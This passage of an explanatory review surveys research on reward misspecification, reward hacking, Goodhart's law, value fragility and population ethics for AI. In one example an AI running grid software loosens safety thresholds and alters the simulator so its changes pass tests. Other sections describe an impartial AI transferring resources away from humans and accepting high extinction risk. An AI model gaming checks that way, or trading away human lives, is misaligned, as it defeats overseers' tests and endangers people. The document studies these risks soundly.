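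They also calculate how large such a reversal can be when each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Suppose the two models' probabilities for what happens next never differ by more than one percentage point. If the AI effectively plans 10 steps ahead, the models can favour different policies, each by at most about 0.8 out of a possible total reward of 10. At 100 steps, the limit is almost 50 out of 100. The proof adds up the errors on two policies, as the derivation of 2*e* does.

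### When utility is a weighted sum of features

Options often differ in several features that the AI and people weight differently. Let *x* be a list of changes to the features, *w* people's weights and *v* the AI's. The change in people's utility is *w* · *x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …, and the change in the AI's is *v* · *x*. Suppose any change is possible if its length, √(*x*₁² + *x*₂² + …), is at most *r*.

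The AI does best by going the full distance in the direction of its own weights, so it picks *x* = *rv*/|*v*|. This gives people

*w* · *x* = *r*|*w*| cos *θ*,

where *θ* is the angle between the two weight vectors. If people had chosen for themselves, they would have gone in the direction of *w* and gained *r*|*w*|. The AI's choice therefore gives them the cosine of the angle times the best achievable gain. Beyond 90 degrees the cosine is negative, and people would have been better off if the AI had done nothing.

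For example, suppose people give shorter hospital waits a weight of 3 and cleaner air a weight of 4.

| AI's weights (waits, air) | Angle | Share of the best gain that people get |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 0° | 100% |
| 4, 3 | 16° | 96% |
| 1, 0 | 53° | 60% |
| 4, −3 | 90° | 0% |
| 1, −1 | 98° | −14% |

People lose very little here when the angle between the two sets of weights is small, and even an AI that ignores air quality gives them more than half of what they could have had. But with many features, two sets of weights picked at random are nearly always close to a right angle. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that this holds for almost all reward functions. An AI with arbitrary weights would therefore do people little good, but also little harm, as long as every direction of change is possible.

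Suppose the town has a fixed budget that buys one unit of improvement in total, split in any way between waits and air. The AI, which gives waits a weight of 4 and air a weight of 3, spends everything on waits. People get 3, whereas spending everything on air would have given them 4. The angle between the AI's weights and people's is still only 16 degrees, but the AI has picked the worst way to spend the budget from people's point of view. Everyone would like more of both, but the fixed budget leaves only trade-offs between them, and the AI and people rank those in opposite order.

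For this reason, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), measure the angle using only the directions the environment allows. By that measure, the angle in the budget example is 180 degrees. They also ask when a change of policy is guaranteed not to hurt people if all we know is that the angle is at most some *θ* below 90 degrees. A change at an angle *φ* from the AI's weights could be as far as *φ* + *θ* from people's weights, and people lose if that exceeds 90 degrees. The change is therefore guaranteed to be safe only if the AI gains at least sin *θ* times the most it could gain from a change of that size, which is half of that maximum when *θ* is 30 degrees.

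This guarantee depends on a correct upper limit for the angle. It also doesn't cover changes that fail the test, many of which would be good for people. And as an AI optimises harder, it reaches more of the constraints that turn a small angle into a large one.

### Can improving one reward never lower another?

In reinforcement learning, an AI learns by trial and error to maximise a reward function, which scores its actions in each situation. The reward is usually a proxy for what people want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues call two reward functions "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, improving a policy according to one function can never make it worse according to the other.

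They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together.

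The first proxy is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot could also choose at random whether to clean a room, the proxy could rank two options differently from the owner. Cleaning only the attic is worth 1 point both to the owner and under the proxy. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with a 90% chance is worth 1.9 to the owner but only 0.9 under the proxy.

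Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If an AI can use any policy, including random ones, then two non-constant reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically. For policies that can depend on the past, the proof uses the same kind of gamble as in the town. The AI flips a weighted coin at the start to decide whether to follow the best policy or the worst one throughout.

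Policies without memory need a different proof, because an AI that flips a coin between left and right at every step wanders instead of committing to a direction. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so if small adjustments are possible in every direction, two functions with different weights will disagree about some adjustment. This remains true if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that act almost without randomness.

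The result is different when the AI can choose from only a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues show that every reward function then has a non-constant proxy that ranks the policies differently but never reverses a pair. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that this requires one more condition. The condition fails, for instance, when there are only two distinct policies, because a non-constant proxy must rank one above the other and so either matches the true ranking or reverses it. This correction rarely matters in practice.

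The theorem rules out a proxy that is safe however much it is optimised and whichever policies are available. It doesn't show how much people would lose, since even the smallest reversal counts. A policy that people would love but that scores poorly on the proxy also counts, although training is unlikely to find it. As Skalse and colleagues put it, an AI probably won't solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They say their definition is arguably too strict, and their proofs cover only environments with finitely many states and actions. Still, they conclude that rewards learned from human feedback are almost certainly hackable, and they recommend checking the resulting policy before using it.

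*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition that is closer to what people worry about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some ordinary "base" policy, and it counts as hackable only if the policy that maximizes it is worse for people than the base policy. In one example, a traffic policy does worse than typical human drivers because it keeps cars waiting on a motorway slip road indefinitely.

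### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Since some reversal is almost unavoidable, later researchers have tried to measure how far apart two reward functions are. Comparing their numbers directly is misleading, partly because rescaling a function changes its numbers but not its ranking. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also point out in *STARC* (2023) that a function whose numbers are all tiny is very close to its own negative, which ranks everything in the opposite order.

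Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC. It first removes two kinds of difference that never affect which policy is best: differences in scale, and rewards that cancel out over time, such as a bonus that the AI gains when it enters a room and loses when it leaves. EPIC then measures how closely the remaining rewards are correlated across a chosen sample of situations. They prove that if an AI follows the best policy for one function, its loss according to the other is at most a multiple of the distance.

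That multiple can be very large because it includes a factor for how much more often a situation might arise for the AI than in the sample. With 100 states, 4 actions and a uniform sample, this factor alone can reach 40,000, so a small distance may guarantee very little.

STARC distances also account for how the environment responds to the AI's actions. The distance is zero exactly when both functions rank all policies identically. For other pairs, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues bound the most that people could lose when the AI switches to a policy that its own function ranks at least as high. This maximum loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies for people, always lies between two fixed multiples of the distance.

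Gleave and colleagues pointed out that no distance between reward functions can guarantee a minimum loss in every environment. For example, if an AI's actions have no effect on what happens, its preferences can't cause any loss. STARC avoids this problem by measuring the distance separately for each environment, and it treats all reward functions as equivalent when actions have no effect.

STARC also predicted loss better than EPIC in tests. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small, randomly generated environments. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC. But in a simulation of a robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent functions was 0.90, when it should have been zero. The distance between a function and its opposite was 1.71. The estimates did rank the four tested functions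 correctly, so they may be useful for choosing between reward functions even if they can't be used to certify that one is safe.

Both distances require a second reward function to compare with the AI's, and nobody has written down humanity's. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward functions learned by different methods or from different data, reasoning that those in a large cluster are more likely to be right. This would help catch mistakes specific to one method, but not mistakes that all the methods share.

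## When does stronger optimisation turn a small error into a large loss?

If an AI's utility function never differs from humanity's by more than *e*, people lose at most 2*e*, however hard the AI optimises. A small error can therefore lead to a large loss only if it is small in familiar situations but much larger in some outcome that a more capable AI could reach. This can happen when an AI optimises a proxy that leaves out something people value. The proxy may serve people well until the AI starts sacrificing what the proxy omits to raise its score.

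### Leaving out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this idea mathematically. A state of the world *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*_L) gives the amount of each of *L* attributes that people value, and people's utility *U*(*s*) rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.

Resources are limited, so people can't have as much as they like of everything. A cost function *C*(*s*) rises with every attribute, and a state *s* is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0. Each attribute *i* also has a minimum, *b*ᵢ.

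The AI's proxy depends on fewer than *L* of the attributes and rises as any of those attributes increases. Starting from the current state, the AI moves through possible states until the proxy is as high as possible. The model assumes nothing else about the route.

The first theorem is that if the AI settles on a final state *s*\*, then every omitted attribute *k* ends at its minimum:

*s*\*ₖ = *b*ₖ.

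As long as some of an omitted attribute remains, the AI can get a higher score by giving up a little of it and using the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes, so it hasn't finished optimising until none of the omitted attribute is left.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content online. People value advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four, and because users have limited attention, the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The designers' objective for the system includes only revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement, which is harder. It omits diversity, which is about as hard to measure as engagement, and well-being, which is much harder.

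Suppose the system starts at (3, 3, 6, 6) and no attribute can fall below 0. The AI first uses up the spare resources, then takes equally from diversity and well-being.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | AI's score | People's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| No spare resources left | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best state for people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
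| Back to the starting total | 6.7 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 13.4 | 18 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For about the first half of the AI's improvement, its score and people's total rise together, so early results would make the proxy look good. As the score gains its last 0.8 points, people's total falls by 3.9. The final loss, measured by people's total, is 20 − 14.1 = 5.9, and people end up worse off than when they started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that every pair of attributes they could have used in the proxy eventually left people worse off.

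### How bad can it get?

People's total can't fall below 14.1 here, because diversity and well-being stop at 0. The second theorem concerns what happens when an omitted attribute can fall much further. It states that the set

{*s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*}

is compact for every utility level *u* if and only if optimising any incomplete proxy can become arbitrarily costly. "Arbitrarily costly" means that for any level *u* and any omitted attribute *k*, there is a number *B* such that if *b*ₖ is below *B*, people end up with a utility of *u* or less.

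A set of states is compact if it includes its own boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Compactness here implies that if one attribute keeps falling, eventually no feasible amount of the others can make up for the loss and keep people's utility above *u*.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, *x* and *y*. Utility is *x* + *y*, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. However much *y* the AI gives up, *x* cannot exceed about 4.3. An AI that maximises only *x* pushes *y* to its minimum, which leaves people with a utility of 4.2 if that minimum is 0, −5.7 if it is −10, and −95.7 if it is −100.

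Compactness fails in another of Neth's examples, where the constraint is *x* + *y* ≤ 5 and utility is *x* + 2*y*. Each unit of *x* that the AI gives up allows one more unit of *y*, which is worth twice as much to people, however much *x* it has already given up. So an AI that maximises only *y* does exactly what people would want. This case seems unusual. Compactness is more plausible where returns diminish, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it holds if, among other conditions, the utility people gain per unit of resources used on an attribute falls towards zero as the attribute grows.

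### Do bounded goals help?

Neth accepts that optimising proxies is dangerous but thinks compactness is the wrong explanation, because compactness doesn't guarantee that people end up worse off than they started. If the recommendation system had begun at (3, 3, 3, 3), the same AI would have left people better off, raising the total from 12 to 14.1.

Compactness also excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value. If people's utility can't fall below some number, every state the cost function allows is at least that good. The cost function alone lets attributes fall without limit, so the set of these states is unbounded. Yet proxies can still fail when utility is bounded. We could compress people's total utility onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing how they rank any two outcomes that are certain, and they would still prefer the starting state to the final one.

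Neth proposes a condition called "Actual Balance" instead. It holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and people would be worse off than today in any possible state where that attribute is at its minimum. The first theorem then implies that an AI that settles on a final state leaves people worse off than they started. The recommendation system meets this condition, because without any diversity people can have a total of at most 17.3, less than the 18 they began with. Neth's condition depends only on how people rank states, so it doesn't matter whether their utility is bounded. But the result concerns only the long run and doesn't show how soon the damage would begin.

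Bounding the AI's score doesn't necessarily help either. If the bounded score ranks states in the same order, the AI still aims for the same final state. A goal that the AI can fully achieve gives it a point at which to stop, but that point may not be a good one. An AI asked to bring revenue and engagement to a combined 10 might stop at (5, 5, 5, 5), which is ideal, but (5, 5, 0, 0) meets the goal equally well and leaves the other two attributes at zero.

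### What if the proxy mentions everything?

Suppose the designers include all four attributes but give revenue ten times the weight of each of the others. The AI then ends near (9.9, 1, 1, 1), and people's total is 12.8, which is worse than the 14.1 they got from the AI that ignored diversity and well-being.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for this. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. If every attribute is bounded, some proxy that rises with every attribute will push people's utility to *η* or below if and only if some efficient state is worth *η* or less to them. In the example, the worst efficient states put everything into a single attribute, as in (10, 0, 0, 0), so the lowest total such a proxy can produce is 10. How much people can lose therefore depends heavily on which trade-offs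 are possible.

Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that agree with people almost everywhere. In their railway example, an AI controls two switches, and two trains crash if both switches make them turn.

| | People's value | AI's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

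The AI agrees with people about three of the four outcomes and chooses the fourth. This doesn't contradict the 2*e* limit, because the AI's error about the crash is as large as the scale allows. The error is small only in that it affects few outcomes. When there are thousands of switches, a test that samples outcomes at random could easily miss it.

Cross and colleagues prove a similar result for worlds that vary continuously. Suppose a proxy passes a test if it only rarely differs from people's values by more than some tolerance. However rare those differences must be, and however small the tolerance, some proxy passes the test and still leads a powerful enough optimiser to the worst possible state. The proof constructs one by adding a very thin spike to the AI's utility function at that state. This shows that disastrous proxies exist, but not that they are likely. Cross and colleagues acknowledge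 that such a function isn't a natural one for training to produce, and they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strict.

### Picking the highest of many noisy scores

Random error can also mislead an optimiser. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. How badly the measure fails depends on how common very large errors are.

Suppose an AI generates many plans and picks the one with the highest score. Each plan's score is its true value plus an error,

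*U* = *V* + *X*,

and the two are independent. If both follow the standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best of a thousand plans will score about 4.6 on average and be worth about 2.3. The best of a million will score about 6.9 and be worth about 3.4. Half the improvement is an illusion, but people still gain from a wider search. More generally, *Photons = Tokens* (2026) notes that a fixed share of the gain in the score is real, equal to the square of the correlation between score and value.

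Now suppose large errors are much more common, so that the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³ when *x* is large. One error in a thousand exceeds 10, but fewer than one plan in 10²³ is worth that much. So nearly every plan that scores above 10 does so because of its error. Such plans are worth about 0.3 on average, compared with about 5 when the errors follow a bell curve. Plans that score above 100 are worth about 0.03 on average, hardly better than a plan picked at random.

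An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of the true value and its tail is sufficiently heavier, selecting for ever higher scores eventually removes the whole gain in true value. The title is a little misleading, since people end up no worse off than if nobody had optimised at all.

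The effect of stronger optimisation depends on how heavy the error's tail is relative to the true value's. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes three regimes, based on results for particular families of distributions. If the true value has the heavier tail, optimisation remains useful. As the error's tail gets relatively heavier, the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers falls to zero and then becomes negative. Once it is negative, further optimisation lowers the expected value, as in the fall from 0.3 to 0.03.

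Kwa and colleagues were particularly interested in language models trained on human feedback. The penalty for straying from the original behaviour usually depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the model often gives responses that used to be very rare. If scores are heavy-tailed, the model's average score can be arbitrarily high while this penalty is arbitrarily small.

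With the 1/*x*³ tail, the original model produces scores above 1,000 once in a billion responses. A model that produces them 1% of the time has an average score at least 10 higher, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 from the original. If it instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 responses, its average still rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. A tiny change in behaviour can therefore raise the average score a lot with little or no real gain.

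Kwa and colleagues found less worrying results when they tested two real reward models, which score a language model's responses, on tens of thousands of sequences of text. The scores mostly looked thin-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. If 1% of a language model's responses were the highest-scoring sequence from this search, its average score would rise by only about 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13. This evidence is limited because both reward models were fairly small and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

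Even when errors have thin tails, selecting harder can stop helping if the size of the error depends on the true value. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true values follow the bell curve, and only plans worth between −1 and 1 have any error, with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from plans worth at most 1, so selecting harder can't raise the average value of the chosen plans above about 1. If the errors were independent of the true values, that average would keep rising. They suspect that some dependence between error and true value explains why, in earlier experiments, optimising a reward model eventually made a language model's responses worse.

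Capping the scores would remove the heavy tail but can introduce a new error. Financial returns really are heavy-tailed, so a capped reward would give a trading AI no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

### Is human value fragile?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, in that the future could lose almost all its worth if a powerful optimiser's values lack even one important part of ours. An optimiser without a value like boredom, for example, might replay one highly enjoyable experience forever. Yudkowsky also mentions optimisers that don't value consciousness or contact with reality, and suggests that small changes to an exact definition of worthwhile happiness would quickly make the happiness it describes worthless.

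Carlsmith reconstructs the argument that stronger optimisation can turn a small error in a utility function into a large loss. Two utility functions may agree closely on the options people normally consider, but an extreme optimiser searches a far larger space, where they no longer agree. The outcome that scores highest on the slightly wrong function is then no better, when scored by the right one, than a random arrangement of matter, which is almost certainly worthless.

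Carlsmith points out that this argument isn't conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. The results on tails offer a partial answer. If errors are thin-tailed and independent, a high score remains good evidence of high value, so the argument fails. If they are heavy-tailed, it may succeed. The differences in Yudkowsky's examples are also larger than they sound. Carlsmith cites the researcher Katja Grace's observation that they are quite specific kinds of "slightly different", and removing consciousness from a description of human values is a large change.

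Carlsmith's main objection is that the argument applies to humans as well. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endless repetition of the best experience, or with a blissful life in a simulation. Two utilitarians might differ slightly about what pleasure is. If even a small difference in values is disastrous under extreme optimisation, each of these people would ruin the future by the others' standards, and perhaps by their own a year later. People might agree after enough reflection, but that is an empirical claim and needs defending.

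Someone could accept this conclusion and say that nobody, human or machine, should have that much power. But Carlsmith thinks many people with that power would create a future that others found far better than worthless. If so, some differences in values are survivable even under extreme optimisation, and those between an AI and humanity might be among them.

### How much would people have to specify?

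*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) names the most extreme version of the fragility claim "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law": virtually any goal, pursued far enough, would end in human extinction. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) approaches a milder version by considering how much information a safe objective would have to contain.

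One example is an AI that manages the software for an electricity grid. It is rewarded for keeping outages low and for software that passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. A very competent AI could cause a catastrophic blackout this way, while an incompetent one would struggle to get a single change approved.

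The designers could forbid this particular trick once they had thought of it, but there may be too many others to list. Marklund and colleagues prove that an objective which keeps a fully capable AI's expected performance above a safety threshold must contain at least

(1/*p*) × *D*

bits of information about what people want. *D* is larger the rarer acceptable outcomes are, and *p* is the highest average chance that a capable AI could bring about any given outcome. If *p* is one in a million, the designers in effect need about a million fallback outcomes, because most of those they name will turn out to be unattainable. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing even one outcome of the grid software might take terabytes.

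The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is a very strong assumption, because someone who learns that a blackout on Monday would be bad can safely infer the same about Tuesday. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. Current AI systems generalise much more broadly than that, so the result is better read as a measure of how much depends on generalisation than as a forecast.

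Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, "Goldilocks' Law". However little information the designers can supply, some proxy, optimised to some limited degree, does better than acting with no information at all. The proof assumes that some of the best uninformed policies are really better than others. In the recommendation example, stopping at the right moment gives people the full 20. The law doesn't show how to recognise that moment, and the AI's own score keeps rising after it has passed. Designers could also update the proxy as conditions change.

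### From a theorem to a catastrophe

Results like these don't necessarily predict what an AI will do. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) criticises treating similar results as predictions in a related literature, on whether AIs will seek power. One of its targets is a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an AI divides resources among regions of the universe. In this model, the AI won't leave a region alone if stripping it would let the AI gain more utility elsewhere than the most it could lose from changes in that region.

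Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, because any sensible planner sometimes moves resources from one place to another. The theorem doesn't show that the transfers would be large enough to disempower humanity, or give any reason to expect the AI to assign a low weight to the region where people live. Designers choose the weights in this model, and Thorstad thinks they could choose a high one for that region. They might also make the AI averse to risk, bound its utilities, or have it ignore any action that people would probably consider catastrophic. An AI clever enough to overpower humanity should be able to understand why people would object, so anyone who predicts disempowerment needs to argue that it wouldn't care.

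Much of this applies to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model too. They assume that the proxy omits something people value and prove what follows. The proof doesn't show how often designers will omit something vital, or whether an AI will optimise single-mindedly enough for the omission to matter.

Thorstad's remedies aren't as simple as they sound, though. The developers of a language model can't directly set how much weight it gives human interests, as they could in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, but have to instil this through training. Bounding its utilities may not change how it ranks outcomes that are certain. Even an AI that gave great weight to everything people value could trade those things off against each other in ways people would hate.

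## Would an impartial AI sacrifice human lives?

An AI could count everyone's wellbeing and still be willing to end human life. Suppose it follows total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, counting every being that can have any. A good year then counts the same whether a neighbour, a stranger or a machine lives it. Most people, however, care more about their own children than about strangers, and more about people who exist than about people who might. Many would also be sorry to see humanity disappear, even if something happier took its place. The AI and humanity can therefore disagree about who counts, how many beings there should be and how much risk to take.

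### Beings that gain more than people do

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining "utility monsters", which gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to them. The philosopher Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine one life millions of times better than the best human lives, but pointed out that a large enough number of lives could have the same effect.

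Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that AI could make such beings real. They assume that suitably designed digital minds could have wellbeing, which is still uncertain. They call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing, and list nine ways a digital mind could become one. It could think thousands of times faster than a person, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one year. Its pleasures also need not fade with boredom or a full stomach, whereas ours do because evolution shaped them to serve reproduction. If wellbeing consists of getting what one wants, a designer could build minds whose desires are easy to satisfy, such as a desire for at least fourteen stars to exist.

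Even the size of our minds may be inefficient. If a mind's wellbeing grows more slowly than the resources it needs, vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most wellbeing, and if it grows faster, a few giant ones would. Human-sized minds would be best only if wellbeing per unit of resources happened to peak at about our size.

One of the nine ways is that software is easy to copy. A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that this conflates one being that outweighs a person with many beings that do so collectively. The distinction matters to anyone who thinks that small benefits to many can't justify a terrible loss to one, but it makes no difference to an AI that only adds up benefits and losses.

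An impartial AI that maximizes total wellbeing would give resources to whoever gains most from the next unit. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's illustrations, the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. If a month is equally good for each of them, that energy produces one month of wellbeing for a person or 120 for digital minds. Each transfer from a person to digital minds therefore raises the total by 119 months, even if it ends the last human life. Doubting that digital minds feel anything offers people little protection, because an AI that put the chance at only 1% would still expect 1.2 months of wellbeing from them, which is more than the person's one month.

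Diminishing returns often make a sum favour sharing, but the AI can build another digital mind instead of giving more to an existing one, so the returns there may hardly diminish. Suppose people get a share *x* of all resources, which is worth √*x* to them, and the rest produces *k*(1 − *x*) for digital minds. The sum is highest when

*x* = 1/(4*k*²).

People receive a quarter if digital minds could get as much out of everything as people could (*k* = 1), and 0.01% if digital minds could get 50 times as much.

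Shulman and Bostrom arrive at the same 0.01% in a quite different way, as a compromise. They accept that a simple utilitarian would transfer everything to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. They then compare three policies:

| | Humans | Super-beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 100% |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% |

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" compares three ways to divide resources: A gives everything to humans, B gives everything to digital minds that benefit far more from resources than humans do, and C gives those minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. To a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99% as good as B. The paper suggests that from an ordinary human perspective, C may be over 90% as good as A, because digital minds could make the world many orders of magnitude richer. A coin toss between A and B would give each side an expected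 half of what it wants, so both should prefer C to the coin toss.

The 90% figure is the weak point, because with the square-root function above, 0.01% of resources is worth only 1% as much to people as having everything. C is good for people only if they would be nearly satisfied with a fortune that is huge by today's standards but tiny by the standards of the time. That may well describe most of us. The harder problem, as Shulman and Bostrom say, is keeping the arrangement stable once a large and capable population of machines has reason to want the last 0.01%. They suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement.

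The problem remains even if we reject utilitarianism. If digital minds qualified for a basic income and multiplied quickly, an equal payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. A payment meant to benefit everyone equally would also go mostly to them, since the money that buys a person one more day might buy a digital mind a year. Under one mind, one vote, they would also control the budget. Shulman and Bostrom think some restrictions on digital minds could be fair, because we would impose them on ourselves in the same position. For instance, if people could duplicate themselves at will, the law might require them to share one vote with their copies.

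Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, found a similar tension in three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI. All three endorse general principles that point toward radically demoting human interests, but recommend fairly conservative policies. A maximiser that had only such a principle would follow it through to its consequences, whereas a human author can stop short of them.

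### How many beings should there be?

Total utilitarianism values the wellbeing of a newly created person as much as the same amount of extra wellbeing for someone who already exists. This leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, give the example of ten billion people with excellent lives and ten thousand billion with barely acceptable ones. The larger population has the higher total if its members are more than a thousandth as well off as those in the smaller one.

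Any formula that fixes this problem creates another. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applies a set of theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius to AI. The simplest theorem has four conditions, each assuming that other things are equal.

- Quality: there is at least one perfectly equal population with very high wellbeing that is at least as good as any population with very low positive wellbeing.
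- Inequality aversion: take any high, middle and low level of wellbeing, and any group at the high level. There is some larger group at the low level such that putting everyone in both groups at the middle level would be at least as good.
- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.
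- Dominance addition: raising the wellbeing of existing people while adding others whose lives are worth living doesn't make a population worse.

Each of the four sounds hard to deny, but no complete and transitive ranking can satisfy them all. In the populations below, 100 represents an excellent life and 3 represents a life barely worth living.

| | Members | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
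| P | 1,000 at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Q | 1,000 at 101 and 99,000 at 1 | 200,000 | 2 |
| R | 100,000 at 2 | 200,000 | 2 |
| S | 100,000 at 3 | 300,000 | 3 |

By dominance addition, Q is at least as good as P. By inequality aversion, R is at least as good as Q. (If 99,000 extra people aren't enough for this, a larger number will be, and the argument is the same.) By egalitarian dominance, S is better than R. So S is better than P. But if P is the excellent population required by the quality condition, P is at least as good as S.

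An AI that maximises the total chooses S and so rejects the quality condition. An AI that maximises the average chooses P and rejects dominance addition, because it ranks Q far below P even though the original thousand people are better off in Q and none of the added people has a bad life.

Arrhenius's better-known theorem shows that every complete ranking of populations implies at least one of six conclusions. The Repugnant Conclusion is one. In Eckersley's informal summary, the others are that:

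- adding a few horribly tortured people can be better than adding many people with positive wellbeing;
- a less equal population can be better than an equal one of the same size, despite a lower total and average;
- a population can be better than another of the same size in which everyone is happier;
- adding some people can be bad when adding a larger and worse-off group would be better;
- no number of wonderful new lives could make up for one person's slipping from just above zero to just below it.

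Eckersley concludes that an AI making high-stakes decisions about lives should not have an objective function in the strict sense, meaning one that ranks every pair of outcomes. Learning the function from human feedback wouldn't help, because the result would still rank every pair and so break a condition. Mixing total and average wellbeing wouldn't help either, because a mixture that looks sensible for today's population could make the average irrelevant once technology allowed a much larger population. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to decide which condition to give up while people disagree so much about it, and prefers objectives that build in uncertainty.

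The theorem is sound, but it counts less against AI in particular than Eckersley suggests. It applies to anyone who can compare every pair of populations, and Eckersley says it covers the quality-adjusted life years that Britain's National Health Service already uses. This causes a health service little trouble because few of its decisions depend on how many people should ever exist, but an AI able to create billions of minds might have to choose between P and S. If people firmly hold all four convictions, they have no complete ranking for that AI to share, so any utility function it has will conflict with their convictions in some cases.

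Aliman and Kester believe they can avoid this problem by having people rank whole transitions, including how it feels to contemplate them, instead of outcomes alone. Someone in the small happy population would be appalled to move to the large one, but someone in the large population might be just as appalled by the reverse, which could involve mass death. This fits how people judge such cases. However, "better" then depends on where one starts, so there is no longer a single ranking of outcomes.

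### How much risk of extinction is worth taking?

Let *v* be the value of carrying on as we are, *V* the value of a future that AI has transformed for the better, and 0 the value of extinction. If trying for the transformed future carries a probability *p* of extinction, a maximiser will try when (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *v*, which means whenever

*p* < 1 − *v*/*V*.

An AI that considers the transformed future a thousand times as good as the present course will accept any risk up to 99.9% to reach it. If people consider no possible future more than twice as good as the present course, they will accept a risk of at most 50%. At risks between 50% and 99.9%, the AI would take a gamble that people would refuse, as in the earlier disaster example.

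The gap widens if the gamble is repeated. Suppose each gamble has a 50% chance of extinction and otherwise slightly more than doubles the value of the future. An AI whose utility has no upper limit accepts every time, and after ten rounds the chance that anyone survives is less than one in a thousand. People whose utility has the limit described above would refuse even a second gamble.

The threshold for acceptable risk can be high even without impartiality. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people alive now, whose average remaining life he puts at 40 years, and leaves out future generations and digital minds. If an AI far more capable than humans kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was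 below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If it added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

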